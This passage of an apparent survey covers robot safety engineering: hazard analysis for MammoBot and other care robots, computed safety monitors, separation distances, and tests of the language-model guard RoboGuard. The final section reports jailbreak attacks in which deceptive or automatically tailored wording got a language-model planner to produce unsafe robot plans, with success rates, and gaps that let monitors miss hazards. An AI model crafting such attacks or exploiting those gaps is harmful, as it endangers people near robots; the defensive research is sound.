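Guiochet admits that the method has several limits. It covers only hazards that arise from the robot's tasks, so analysts need other techniques for hazards such as electrocution or explosion. The diagrams leave out conditions such as poor lighting, which can change both the deviations and their consequences. Analysts also need expertise to decide what counts as one hazard. For example, Guiochet lists falls caused by the robot separately from other falls because they need different remedies, even though they injure the patient in the same way.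 Guiochet accepts that no technique finds every hazard but concludes that these guide words are enough to find all the major ones. Three projects cannot establish this without a complete list of hazards to check the results against.

### MammoBot and its supervisors

During a mammogram, the patient has to hold a strenuous position while the machine takes an X-ray. Some patients lack the upper-body strength to do this, and radiographers cannot hold them up because of the radiation. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed MammoBot, a prototype that supports such patients with two robot arms. The arms could not provide this support if a safety monitor kept them away from people.

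MammoBot's task supervisor holds back each step until its conditions are met. For example, the radiographer cannot take an X-ray until the system has verified the patient's posture. The radiographer also supervises the robot, approving each planned movement and watching the arms. The radiographer and the patient can each halt the arms by saying "stop" or using an interface. The sensors keep working during a halt so that the session can resume safely. Separate emergency stops disable the motors in hardware.

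The researchers drew a diagram of the session with help from radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and people with limited mobility. They then analysed it using two methods.

SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) adapts HAZOP to computer-based systems and uses five guide words. "Omission" means the robot fails to do something it should, and "commission" means it does something without a valid reason. "Early" and "late" concern timing, and "value" covers wrong data or a wrong physical output, such as too much force. The team applied these guide words to the 18 actions and decisions in the diagram and identified 77 deviations. They rated 33 of them "high", a level that includes any credible path to harming the patient.

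Early deviations are rated high much more often than late ones. Seven of the 12 early deviations are high, including an arm that moves before the patient is ready and a release while the patient's position is still unstable. Ten of the 14 late deviations are only annoyances, and the two rated high are both late interventions by the supervisor, one in detecting a fault and the other in responding to a request to stop. The robot's own actions are mostly dangerous when they come too soon. If MammoBot's designers must prioritise computing time, the stop command should come well ahead of the movement planner.

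In STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, analysts model a system as controllers that act on processes and receive feedback. A controller can be a program or a person. The analysts then look for unsafe control actions, which include leaving out a necessary action, taking one that is dangerous in the circumstances, acting at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and stopping too soon or carrying on too long. Next they look for reasons a controller might do this, such as missing feedback or a mistaken idea of what the system is doing. They turn the results into constraints on the design.

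Stefanakos and colleagues applied STPA only to the people in the room, since SHARD had covered the equipment. They found 35 unsafe control actions at particular stages, plus seven common errors that could occur at any stage, such as misreading an indicator or trusting the automation too much. A radiographer may accept the posture before the patient has settled, or trigger the X-ray without checking that the patient is still. A patient may flinch, misunderstand an instruction or be unable to say that something hurts. A clearer screen could help the radiographer, but a frightened patient needs a nearly effortless way to stop the robot.

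According to the study, many hazards came from bad timing, premature action and misread system states, with no broken part involved. This is plausible for a robot that a patient would meet once every three years. However, the methods made this result likely, because two of SHARD's five guide words are about timing and the team used STPA only to look for human errors. The SHARD table also contains many ordinary faults, such as drifting calibration and failed cameras. The study therefore shows that a search for broken parts alone would miss many hazards, but it doesn't show which kind of hazard would cause more injuries.

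### How the analysis changed the requirements

The MammoBot team started with 19 requirements, tightened all of them and added eight. The team attributes seven of these 27 changes to STPA alone, including a check on the patient's wellbeing before each X-ray and a display that makes clear when an automated decision is still provisional. STPA and SHARD overlap more than this count suggests, though, because the SHARD table also recommends checking on the patient before each new step.

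One original requirement was that the robot must stop at once when the radiographer or patient asks. In the new version, the stop must reach the whole system through a priority channel that works whatever state the screen is in. Another requirement is that the robot must wait for a minimum time after the patient changes position. A third is that the X-ray must stay locked until the patient is stable, the arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed, all at the same time.

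Such locks reduce permissiveness. If each of the four checks detected readiness 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four would detect it in only about 81% of the cases where everything was ready. In the rest, a tired patient would have to hold a painful position for longer. The study doesn't report detection rates, so the designers will have to measure how often the locks cause needless delays.

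Choosing a safe state is also difficult. One new requirement has the arms move to a low-force, low-rigidity posture after a fault or interruption, but the SHARD table gives a high rating to removing support while the patient still relies on it. The requirement and the rating are compatible only if the low-force posture still carries enough of the patient's weight, which needs testing with a weighted mannequin before any patient tries it.

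*Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues, 2021) raises the same problem for a robot that helps people into a jacket or gown. Standards often recommend an emergency stop, but stopping can harm someone who has one arm in a sleeve or who depends on the robot for balance.

### From a hazard to a rule

A safety monitor needs a variable to read and a value at which to act, so a hazard such as "the patient may fall" must first be translated into those terms. In *Définition de règles de sécurité-innocuité vérifiables en ligne pour des systèmes autonomes*, Mekki-Mokhtar, Blanquart and colleagues at LAAS-CNRS present a method for doing this, using MIRAS as their example. They start from the HAZOP-UML tables and extract safety conditions, each of which is sufficient to avoid a dangerous situation. They then put each condition through a series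 of questions.

Analysts ask whether sensors can observe the variables in the hazardous condition. If so, they look for a margin, a range of values in which the situation is not yet dangerous but is getting close. The edge of that range becomes the trigger. If an intervention can then bring the robot back to a safe state in time, the trigger and the intervention together make a rule.

One hazard is that the patient tries to stand while the robot is out of position. Suppose the patient can rise safely if the robot is within 40 centimetres of the chair, and a sensor measures this gap to within 5 centimetres. The designers could then have the monitor block the lift whenever the reading exceeds 35 centimetres. The patient stays seated, which is a safe state, while the robot moves closer.

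Other conditions of the same task would need different treatment:

- A hand is either on the handle or off it, so there is no intermediate value to serve as a warning. If the patient can let go briefly without falling, the designers can use a margin of time instead and have the robot stop lifting after, say, half a second.
- If a switch to walking mode during the lift would free the wheels at once, there would be no margin of either kind. A monitor would always react too late, so the designers need an interlock, a mechanism that makes the switch impossible.
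- No sensor on the robot measures dizziness. The designers could add sensors or find another safeguard. Failing that, they would have to change the design or the way people use the robot, perhaps by requiring a nurse to be present.

Mekki-Mokhtar and colleagues obtained more than thirty rules for MIRAS in this way. They wrote the rules in a temporal logic that includes clock times, so a rule can contain a limit such as half a second. They had not yet built the rules into a monitor. The number of rules is not a measure of how many of the hazards they cover. The robot's designers and safety experts have to set the margins together, balancing protection against needless stops. *Case Study Report* describes how LAAS later applied the approach to an industrial robot, using a tool that computes the rules from the conditions and the available interventions.

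### Ethical hazards

A robot can also harm people by spying on them, deceiving them or making them dependent on it. Standards list such ethical hazards but do not describe how to find them in a particular robot. *X-HAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2025) adapts the guide words for this purpose and is meant to let people without technical training take part.

X-HAZOP has two stages. In the first, participants write and improve stories or plain descriptions of the robot, using guide words such as "too much" and "late" to find where a reader would get confused. In the second, they compare the robot with what its user expects. They might ask what would happen if the robot acted earlier or with less autonomy than the user expects, or had the opposite effect.

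Menon and colleagues tried the second stage with five university researchers and thirteen school students aged 13 to 17. Both groups considered a robot that reminds someone to take medicine, offers a video call when it detects loneliness, and suggests stretching after a period without movement. The resulting table has 16 entries, including loss of privacy, intimidation and a preference for the robot over human company.

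Three of the entries were not in BS 8611, the British standard on the ethical design of robots. A person whom the robot keeps treating as lonely may begin to doubt their own feelings. They may also come to see company as a cure for something bad instead of a pleasure in itself. Someone from a culture that values stillness may gradually lose touch with it because the robot keeps telling them to move.

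An engineer working through a message diagram would probably miss these hazards. But the evidence for the method is thin. Neither group got through all the guide words and functions, and nobody tried to find ethical hazards without the method for comparison. Three-quarters of those who answered the question thought they would have missed at least one hazard without the method, but people are poor judges of what they would have missed. Fiction writers tried the first stage separately, on their own stories, so nobody has yet tested the two stages together. No frail older people took part, although they are among the most likely users of such robots.

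These hazards are also harder to turn into rules for a supervisor. No sensor can detect that someone has begun to doubt their own feelings, and by the time it shows in their behaviour, the harm may have begun months earlier. A supervisor could easily count prompts and limit them per day, but the right limit would be a guess. It may be better to change the design so that users can switch off the loneliness prompts.

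### How much a hazard analysis can establish

Analysts' diagrams limit the hazards they can find, however imaginative the analysts are. For the dressing robot, Delgado Bellamy and colleagues had one researcher carry out the analysis and another look for its weaknesses. The analysis identified 105 hazards from robot errors, using SHARD with UML, and 41 from user errors, using STPA, but it left out injuries to pets and relatives who might wander into the robot's reach. Adding every such visitor to every step would create too many combinations to work through.

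Hazard analysis can also miss harm that builds up slowly. A robot that helps a little too often may do nothing wrong on any given day and still leave its user less able to dress alone. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues suggest adding the guide word "periodically", so that analysts have to consider the effects of an action the robot repeats for months. They also suggest having healthcare experts judge those effects.

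The analyses also do not estimate how often deviations occur. Guiochet notes that the likelihood of a deviation is usually too complex to estimate or impossible to obtain. The number of entries does not measure likelihood either. The MIRAS analyst recorded patient fatigue 75 times and a collision with the patient 28 times, which shows only that more deviations lead to fatigue. In the MammoBot analysis, 33 of 77 deviations are rated "high", so the ratings do not show which of those 33 to deal with first.

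Defenders of these methods can reply that they can be used before the robot is built, when there are no failure rates to measure and no trials in which a volunteer could be injured. Changing a written requirement is also much cheaper than rebuilding a gripper or retraining staff. The MammoBot team rewrote its rules for X-rays and arm movements while the system was still a laboratory prototype with a mock-up of the X-ray machine.

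This is a good reason to do a hazard analysis early, but the result isn't evidence that the finished robot is safe. Stefanakos and colleagues accept this and treat their requirements as a starting point for testing. The analysis also goes out of date whenever the design changes. HAZOP-UML makes it easier to update, because the analysts work from the same diagrams as the developers and can trace which rows a change affects.

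## Safety rules that are computed and proved

A hazard analysis can produce rules such as "block the lift when the robot is more than 35 centimetres from the chair". A robot may need dozens of these rules, and engineers who write them by hand can easily produce one that reacts too late, contradicts another or keeps the robot from doing its job. Several research groups therefore use computers to derive the rules or prove properties of them. This works best when the rules use few variables, because the computer can then check every case.

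### The argument over independence

The main controller of a modern robot is a large program, often with learned components, that engineers keep changing, so nobody can check all of it. A separate safety monitor with a few rules is small enough to check thoroughly, and it keeps working when the main software crashes or computes a bad trajectory. Engineers can also replace the planner without verifying the monitor again. Masson mentions a tour-guide robot that ran for five months with such a monitor on its own hardware, though a successful run does not show how many accidents the monitor prevented.

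The objection to a simple monitor is that it has too little information to judge context. Distance and speed alone do not distinguish a worker who is reaching for a part from one who is about to fall onto the arm, so the rules have to assume the worst in both cases. Some designers prefer to give the supervisor more information. In one design that Masson discusses, the supervisor keeps a model of the surroundings and predicts how the situation will develop, so it can intervene earlier and less drastically.

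However, a richer model usually depends on the kind of software the monitor is supposed to guard against. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) argues that estimates from deep-learning models are not trustworthy enough for safety-critical decisions. A monitor that takes its description of the surroundings from the main controller also inherits the controller's errors. The usefulness of a richer model therefore depends largely on whether designers can supply the missing context with a measurement simple enough to trust.

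*Online Safety Monitoring Using Safety Modes* adds the robot's current task as context. It gives a factory robot several safety modes, each with its own permitted ranges for key physical variables. For example, a driving mode could permit high speed with the arm folded, and a picking mode could permit an extended arm at low speed. But if the monitor relies on the main controller to report the task, a fault in that controller can make the monitor use the wrong mode.

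### From an invariant to a rule

LAAS-CNRS developed the Safety Monitoring Framework (SMOF) to compute rules for independent monitors. In *SMOF*, Machin, Guiochet and colleagues (2018) built it around safety margins. Engineers start with safety invariants, usually from a HAZOP-UML analysis, and model each one separately.

Masson works through an invariant for a Kuka factory robot that has an arm on a mobile platform. The arm must not be extended when the platform's speed is at or above a limit. For illustration, suppose the limit is 1 metre per second, the platform gains at most 1 metre per second each second, and the brakes take effect 0.2 seconds after the monitor detects a problem. The speed can rise by 0.2 metres per second during that delay, so the margin has to start at 0.8 metres per second.

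Three speed ranges and two arm positions combine into six states. A state is catastrophic if it breaks the invariant. It is a warning state if the robot could reach a catastrophic state from it in one step of the model.

| | Below 0.8 m/s | From 0.8 to just under 1 m/s | 1 m/s or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm folded | Safe | Warning | Warning |
| Arm extended | Safe | Warning | Catastrophic |

The engineers then describe each intervention's effect and the conditions under which it works. Braking keeps the speed from rising into the next range, but only if it starts as soon as the speed enters the margin. If braking started at 0.95 metres per second, the platform would pass the limit before the brakes took hold. A second intervention stops the arm from extending, but works only while the arm is folded.

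Next, the program searches for a strategy, which assigns interventions to the warning states. With two interventions, each warning state can have neither, either or both, so three warning states allow 4³ = 64 strategies. The program builds strategies step by step and drops a partial one as soon as it can rule it out. It tests the candidates with NuSMV, a model checker, which explores every possible sequence of states in a model.

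A strategy has to pass two tests, which SMOF expresses in temporal logic:

- **Safety**, written AG ¬*cata*, means that no sequence of states ever leads to a catastrophic state.
- **Permissiveness**, written AG EF *s*, means that the robot can always still get to state *s*, whatever has happened so far. By default this must hold for every state *s* that is not catastrophic.

If the monitor can only brake, its one safe strategy is to brake whenever the speed enters the margin, even with the arm folded, because it cannot stop the arm from extending once the platform is above the limit. The robot then never exceeds 1 metre per second, so it cannot reach the state "fast with the arm folded", and the strategy fails the permissiveness test.

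When the engineers add the arm block, the program finds exactly one strategy that passes both tests. The monitor stops a folded arm from extending when the platform moves at 0.8 metres per second or faster, and brakes if the arm is already extended when the speed enters the margin. Braking always starts in time because the arm cannot extend while the speed is within the margin.

### Safe rules that make a robot useless

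The Kuka robot might have managed without its top speed, but a robot from the French company Sterela had a more serious problem. It drives along airport runways at night and measures the brightness of the lamps with a sensor that sticks out from its side, 15 to 20 centimetres above them. The monitor must prevent collisions, and at first it could intervene only by stopping the robot completely. Stopping whenever anything came close was a safe strategy, but it would have prevented the robot from ever measuring a lamp.

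The two laser scanners at the robot's base could not distinguish a lamp from a person. The engineers added a third scanner on the sensor's support, high enough to miss the lamps but detect anything taller. They also added an intervention that keeps the robot from steering further towards the lamps. With both additions, the program found a strategy that stops the robot for tall obstacles and only restricts its steering for low ones.

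Engineers can also relax the permissiveness test. Another Sterela rule stops the robot when it gets too close to a prohibited zone. The robot then cannot leave by itself, so the default test fails and someone has to walk out and move the robot. The rule passes a weaker test, EF *s*, which requires only that the robot can reach each state from its starting state. Masson criticises the weaker test because a strategy passes whether an intervention puts one state permanently out of reach or nearly all of them.

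Relaxing the safety requirement is riskier. The Kuka robot must not tilt open boxes too far, because parts could fall out. The monitor could stop the arm from rotating but could not stop the gripper from picking up a box that was already tilted. Kuka said falls in the storage area were not very dangerous because the parts would not fall far, so the engineers could limit the rule to other areas. They also found a strategy that kept the original rule but required a lock on the gripper.

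Even the default permissiveness test shows only that the robot can get back to work, not how often it will have to stop. A monitor that halts the robot every few seconds and then releases it could pass.

### What the industrial cases add

Independent monitors cover only some of a robot's hazards. On the Kuka robot, the monitor could handle 7 of 13 invariants. The Sterela analysis found ten highly critical hazards, of which the monitor could address four. Engineers left another five to operating rules and one to the robot's mechanical design.

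Engineers first had to reformulate one of the four rules. In an emergency landing, the robot must clear the runway quickly, but they could not guarantee that its battery, navigation and motors would all work. They decided that the operator would fetch the robot instead, which requires knowing where it is, so the new rule was that the robot must stop if it loses communication. A monitor can easily check this, but the plan now also depends on how fast the operator reaches the robot.

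The same project reached the limits of the search program. A model with a single obstacle, treated as a point, had 16 warning states. A more realistic model with several obstacles in five zones had 94, which allow about 4 × 10⁵⁶ strategies. The thorough search did not finish in a reasonable time. A faster one took four minutes and found no strategy, although one existed. Masson wrote out the strategy suggested by the simpler model, and a check with NuSMV, which is much easier than a search, confirmed that it was safe and permissive.

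Because the program solves each invariant separately, the engineers must also check that the rules are compatible. For example, one rule could make a car brake for the vehicle ahead while another makes it speed up for the vehicle behind. For Sterela, the combined model showed no conflicts among the four rules.

LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* lists a third case, a robot from Kuhn that feeds livestock. These cases show that the method works on real designs and can lead to changes in them while they are still easy to change. The cases do not include accident rates with and without the monitors.

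### How far a robot must stay from a person

SMOF leaves the size of each margin to the engineers. For industrial robots that slow down and stop as people approach, a standard formula gives the protective separation distance, the smallest distance at which the robot can still stop in time:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The first three terms are from the coffee example, and the other three allow for imperfect sensing. In the table, v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, T_r is the robot's reaction time and T_s is its stopping time. The values are for a UR5, a small robot arm, and come from *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026), except for the braking distance, which is calculated here by assuming that the arm slows evenly.

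| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h = v_h(T_r + T_s) | How far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops | 0.8 × (0.08 + 0.15) m = 18.4 cm |
| S_r = v_r T_r | How far the robot moves before it starts braking | 0.3 × 0.08 m = 2.4 cm |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.3 × 0.15 / 2 m ≈ 2.3 cm |
| C | How far part of the body can reach in before the sensor detects it | 8 cm |
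| Z_d | Uncertainty in the person's measured position | 2 cm |
| Z_r | Uncertainty in the robot's position | 2 cm |
| S | Protective separation distance | About 35 cm |

This example assumes the person moves at no more than 0.8 metres per second, a limit the researchers chose because the workspace is small. ISO 13855, a standard for positioning safety sensors, uses 1.6 metres per second for someone walking. At that speed the distance rises to 53 centimetres. If worn brakes also doubled the stopping time, the distance would be about 80 centimetres, so a threshold that was right when the robot was new can become too small.

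The formula comes from a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the current standard for industrial robots, incorporates the specification's content, as *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) describes. Part 2 of the standard, which covers complete robot installations, has a normative annex on the separation distance (ISO, 2025), so anyone who claims to meet the standard by this method has to follow the annex. The standard is written for workplaces, where the people near the robot are adults. Designers of home robots can use the formula too, but they can't assume that children move the way factory workers do.

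Stopping time is much harder to determine for a walking robot. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a humanoid's stopping time depends on how it balances and where it is in its stride. The study therefore calculates the distance from the longest stop measured and treats the result as a bound, not a certified value. It also limits where and how fast the humanoid may walk, since it may be approaching the boundary from the other side.

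### The cost of assuming the worst

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) uses two boundaries to slow a robot gradually as a person approaches. The robot stops when someone is inside the inner boundary and runs at full speed when everyone is outside the outer one. Between the two, its speed rises linearly with the person's distance. With boundaries at 50 and 150 centimetres, for example, the robot would run at half speed when someone is 100 centimetres away. A faster robot needs a larger inner zone, which people enter more often, so raising the top speed can reduce the amount of work done. The study tracks where people stand and uses this to suggest a speed and zones for each workplace.

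Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, tested how much a strict rule costs. Their baseline solves a version of the separation formula for the robot's highest permissible speed, where d is the current distance and a is the braking rate:

v = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT_r − v_h

They set the person's speed to 1.6 metres per second, the reaction time to 0.15 seconds, the braking rate to 2.5 metres per second squared and C to 25 centimetres. At a distance of 1.5 metres, the arm may then move at about 1 metre per second. At 1 metre, it may move at 0.57 metres per second, and at 49 centimetres it must stand still. The rule always assumes the person is walking straight at the robot.

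An alternative method uses the person's measured speed and acceleration to predict how close the person and robot would get if the robot began an emergency stop now. Subtracting C from that distance gives a safety reserve, h. The controller permits only commands under which h shrinks no faster than γh per second, for a chosen constant γ, so the reserve can approach zero but never falls below it. With γ = 9.65, a reserve of 10 centimetres may shrink by at most 97 centimetres per second, and a reserve of 1 centimetre by at most 9.7. Engineers call h a control barrier function.

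In simulations of 15,000 seconds with the same recorded human movements, the baseline completed 41 rounds of a pick-and-place task, while one controller with the new rule completed 994. But that controller could also swerve around the person, while the baseline had to stay on its path, so the baseline's stricter assumptions explain only part of the difference. Swerving is also risky because the arm can hit equipment or confuse the worker. A second new controller, which can also slow down and has to stay near its path, reduced the average path error by 63% in simulation and by about half on a real arm.

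These gains come with a loss of independence, because the new rule is part of the motion controller and needs the person's acceleration, which a distance sensor alone does not provide directly. The prediction also assumes that the acceleration stays constant during the stop. Parma and colleagues rely on C to absorb any error and update the prediction 500 times a second. When the controller finds no safe command, it brakes as hard as it can.

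### A welding cell that can resume work

If a monitor can only stop the robot, someone else has to restart it. *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (Gleirscher and Peleska, 2021) describes a supervisor that also controls when the robot resumes. It oversees a cell in which an operator and a robot share a workbench and a spot welder. The hazards include the operator being near the active welder, and the operator and the robot being at the bench at the same time.

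The supervisor records whether each of three such hazards is inactive, active or mitigated. For example, a hazard becomes active when the operator walks up to the running welder. The supervisor might then switch off the welder and slow the arm, after which the hazard counts as mitigated. Once the operator has left, the supervisor restores normal operation and the hazard becomes inactive again. Three hazards with three phases each give the supervisor at most 3³ = 27 combinations to handle.

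A program selects this behaviour using a model of the whole cell. The model is a Markov decision process, in which the supervisor's possible interventions are choices and other events, such as the operator coming closer, happen with given probabilities. Designers set requirements, such as a limit on the probability of a particular accident, and the program looks for choices that meet them. It can also optimise for a further goal, such as productivity.

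SMOF, by contrast, ensures that no sequence of steps in its model, however unlikely, leads to a catastrophe. Probabilities let a supervisor accept small risks instead of stopping for every remote possibility, but the designers have to estimate the probabilities. If an accident requires the operator to ignore a warning, and operators do this 10% of the time instead of the assumed 1%, accidents will be ten times as likely as the program calculated. Gleirscher and Peleska's guarantee therefore depends on the designers making cautious estimates.

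### Testing the generated code completely

Another program translates the selected behaviour into C++ code, and a translation mistake could undo the guarantee. Because this code generator is hard to verify, Gleirscher and Peleska test its output. They derive a simpler state machine from the same behaviour to use as a reference, and compute a complete test suite, meaning that, under certain assumptions, any program that behaves differently from the reference will fail at least one test.

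A finite number of tests can be enough because many inputs should have the same effect. Suppose the supervisor's decisions depend on whether the operator is within 1 metre and whether the welder is active. These two conditions divide all inputs into four groups. The tests bring the program into each of its states, try one input from each group there, and check from its later responses that it ended up in the right state.

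These tests can miss two kinds of error, which Gleirscher and Peleska check for by analysing the source code. If the code wrongly used 90 centimetres as the boundary, a test with the operator at 70 would not reveal it, so they check that the code has the right conditions. A program with extra states could also pass every test and then fail, for instance by no longer responding to the operator after the thousandth stop, so they check that the code has the same number of control states as the reference.

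A tool also checks the test suite by making many slightly altered copies of the code. The suite should reject every copy that behaves differently. If the original code passes the suite, it responds to every sequence of inputs exactly as the reference does. Whether the reference describes a safe supervisor depends on the model of the cell. The work is in progress, and a version of the supervisor has run in a simulated cell. Whether operators would accept a robot that restarts by itself is still an open question.

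### LeanSafeHRC, a monitor written in a proof language

LeanSafeHRC avoids the translation problem. Rashid wrote it in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check proofs. The theorems are about the same definitions that the monitor runs, so there is no separate version that could differ from the one proved correct.

Once the monitor has assigned a risk level, it consults a policy that lists the permitted actions:

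| Risk level | Continue | Reduce speed | Protective stop | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warning | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Danger | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency | No | No | No | Yes |

The policy permits an emergency stop even at the safe level, because stopping there is unnecessary but not forbidden.

Suppose the warning distance is 1 metre, the stopping distance 50 centimetres and the maximum speed 0.25 metres per second. A person is 80 centimetres away and the arm is moving at 0.4 metres per second, with no excessive force and no emergency signal. The distance triggers a warning. The excessive speed also requires at least a warning, so the level doesn't change. At this level the policy permits three actions, and the monitor chooses the mildest, reducing the speed.

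Rashid's three main theorems are that the robot continues unrestricted only at the safe level ("safe continuation"), that the monitor always selects the mildest permitted action ("minimal intervention"), and that the policy always permits the selected action ("policy soundness"). They hold for every choice of thresholds and every reading.

These results are simple. Each risk level has one fixed action, and a reader can check the four pairs against the table. The proofs are more useful as a safeguard against later changes. If a programmer adds a fifth level and assigns it the wrong action, Lean will reject the old proofs.

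Minimal intervention also differs from SMOF's permissiveness. With a warning distance of 10 metres, LeanSafeHRC might keep a robot slow all day, and the theorem would still hold because slowing down is the mildest action the policy permits at that level.

### What the proofs leave open

In one of Rashid's seven test states, no person is in the workspace, and the monitor correctly lets the robot continue. If a camera fails to detect someone, the monitor receives the same input and again lets the robot continue, without violating any theorem. Masson describes a monitor that enlarges its safety distances when a distance sensor is faulty, which helps if the fault is detected. Parma and colleagues use radar to check the position from their camera.

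The thresholds are just as important. In the example above, suppose the arm speeds up to 1 metre per second with the person 60 centimetres away. LeanSafeHRC still classifies this as only a warning, because two warnings do not count as a danger, and it reduces the speed. But with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, the arm would need about 1.1 metres to stop before meeting someone walking towards it, so even an immediate stop would come too late. The designer could make the robot stop whenever a person is within 1.1 metres, but it would then have to stop even when it is barely moving. A threshold that varies with speed, like the separation distance, avoids this.

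LeanSafeHRC also evaluates each state without regard to earlier ones, so if a person stands right at the warning distance, small measurement errors could make the robot speed up and slow down repeatedly. SMOF's models do include some history, such as whether the speed has just entered the margin.

A correct monitor does not make the whole robot safe. For example, a monitor may correctly stop the wheels while an arm it does not control keeps moving. Benjumea and colleagues point out that Safe-ROS does not prove how the interaction between the robot's main software and its safety system makes the whole robot safe. They want a broader safety argument that also covers safe states, recovery and fault tolerance.

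Finally, none of these methods can guarantee a requirement that no variable represents. LeanSafeHRC's inputs include distance, speed and force, but not whether the person is frightened or has refused the coffee. The theorem about RoboGuard likewise covers only the constraints that the language model wrote. Rashid could add "the person has refused" as a yes-or-no input and extend the proofs to it, but another part of the system would still have to recognise the refusal.

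## Tests of language models as supervisors

A safety monitor can enforce "no faster than 0.25 metres per second near a person" because sensors measure speed and distance. The rule "do not harm anyone" specifies no measurable quantity, so to apply it a supervisor has to work out which objects and actions could cause harm in the robot's current surroundings. For example, a kitchen knife is harmless in a drawer and useful to a cook, but dangerous in a toddler's hand.

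Programmers would struggle to list every such case, because 200 kinds of object, 20 kinds of place and 10 kinds of person already give 40,000 combinations. Earlier ethical layers avoided this problem by handling only narrow situations, such as a single simulated hole or a therapy session with six rules. Language models learn from text that covers much of what people know about knives, cooks and toddlers, so a designer can write a short rule and let the model apply it. However, the model can make mistakes that are hard to predict, and users may find wordings that stop it from applying the rule.

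### How RoboGuard turns a rule into a constraint

RoboGuard reduces the second risk by withholding the user's words from the language model that writes its constraints. A different model responds to the user and plans the robot's actions.

The robot's world model is a graph, a set of points with links between them. Some points are regions the robot can drive to, and others are objects or people. The links show which regions connect and from which region the robot can reach each object. The simplest example from Ravichandran and colleagues has two regions and one command, "goto", so a plan can contain only two actions, goto(region 1) and goto(region 2).

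Suppose region 2 is a changing room that someone is using, and the designer's rule is to respect privacy. The model could then write this constraint:

G ¬goto(region 2)

In linear temporal logic, G means "at every step" and ¬ means "not", so the robot must never go to region 2. Another operator, F, means "eventually". If region 1 is the space in front of an emergency exit, a rule against blocking exits could become:

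G (goto(region 1) → F ¬goto(region 1))

The robot may then drive up to the exit but has to move on afterwards.

To test a plan, RoboGuard turns the constraints into an automaton, a simple machine that changes state with each action in the plan. The robot may carry out the plan only if the automaton ends in an acceptable state. For the privacy constraint, the automaton needs only two states: it starts in "kept", and goto(region 2) switches it permanently to "broken". For the exit constraint, goto(region 1) switches it to "must still leave", and any other action switches it back. A plan to visit region 1 and then region 2 satisfies the exit constraint but breaks the privacy constraint, so RoboGuard rejects it.

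After a rejection, the robot has to follow the constraints instead of the plan. The published algorithm doesn't keep the harmless steps, so a user who requests a long errand with one forbidden stop may get none of the errand done. A guard that removed only the forbidden step would be more permissive, although the remaining steps might no longer make sense together.

### How many unsafe plans got through

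Ravichandran and colleagues gave RoboGuard three rules: respect privacy, do not harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. They tested it on seven kinds of harmful request, including blocking an emergency exit, secretly watching someone and driving into a person. They worded each request ten ways and ran the resulting 70 prompts in simulations of a small indoor, a large indoor and an outdoor setting. This gave 210 trials for each method of eliciting harmful behaviour and more than 1,500 in total. The simulations used maps from a real robot, with objects and regions added or removed at random.

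| How the user tried to get an unsafe plan | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed deceptive wording | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Wording that a program tailored to the planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Tailored wording, using RoboGuard's decisions | – | 2.5% |
| Tailored wording, using RoboGuard's internal state and the world model | – | 5.2% |

The planner's own training stopped nearly all plain requests, but tailored wording got past it in about 194 of 210 trials. With RoboGuard, about 5 unsafe plans got through, rising to about 11 when the attacker had the most information.

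In tests on a real wheeled robot, all 35 harmful prompts with tailored wording produced an unsafe plan without RoboGuard, and none did with it. With only 35 trials, the true failure rate with RoboGuard could still be as high as about 8%, at the 95% confidence level. The researchers attribute the better result than in simulation to easier scenes, since they could make the simulated ones harder.

RoboGuard did not prevent the robot from completing any safe task in simulation or on the real robot. However, most of these tasks, such as finding a place to sit or counting chairs, were far from breaking a rule. A better test of permissiveness would include safe requests that resemble harmful ones, such as bringing a hammer to a carpenter. One supplementary test, which used rules for a disaster-response robot, came closer. RoboGuard kept the robot out of hazardous areas but still let it check for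 a fire near a desk, as the test required.

In the office-building scenes, the guard let through 4.3% of unsafe plans when its model reasoned step by step about each rule before writing constraints, and 12.8% when the model wrote them directly. Making the model's output more random raised the rate without reasoning to 25.7% but left the rate with reasoning unchanged.

The planner, the guard and the program that tailored the wording all used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Newer models would probably write better constraints, but they would also help an attacker find better wording, so the failure rate today could be higher or lower.

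### Why a correct algorithm can enforce the wrong constraint

RoboGuard's theorem, like the proofs for machine-checked monitors, assumes its starting conditions, so it cannot reveal a missing constraint. Suppose a user wants something to hit someone with, and the world model contains a knife and a hammer. If the guard's language model classifies only the knife as a weapon, it writes no constraint about the hammer, and the algorithm approves a plan to fetch the hammer, as the theorem guarantees. Some test scenes required the model to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon, and the researchers cite such subtle meanings as one reason for missing constraints.

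Since the algorithm makes no mistakes of its own, the failure rates in the table measure how often the language model misinterpreted a rule. Designers can at least inspect the constraints, because the model has to give a reason for each one. If the robot fetched a hammer, a designer can check whether the constraint was missing or the reasoning was wrong. A model that only answered yes or no would give the designer much less information about the failure.

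The constraints also depend on the world model. In one physical trial, the researchers had the robot try to find a person and drive into them. Its world model contained no person at first, so RoboGuard let it explore. When the robot detected someone, RoboGuard wrote a constraint that kept it away from them. This worked because the detection came early enough. If the robot's camera had missed the person, RoboGuard would have had no constraint to enforce. Shielding the model from the user's words does not prevent missed detections, and Ravichandran and colleagues say that perception needs its own safeguards.

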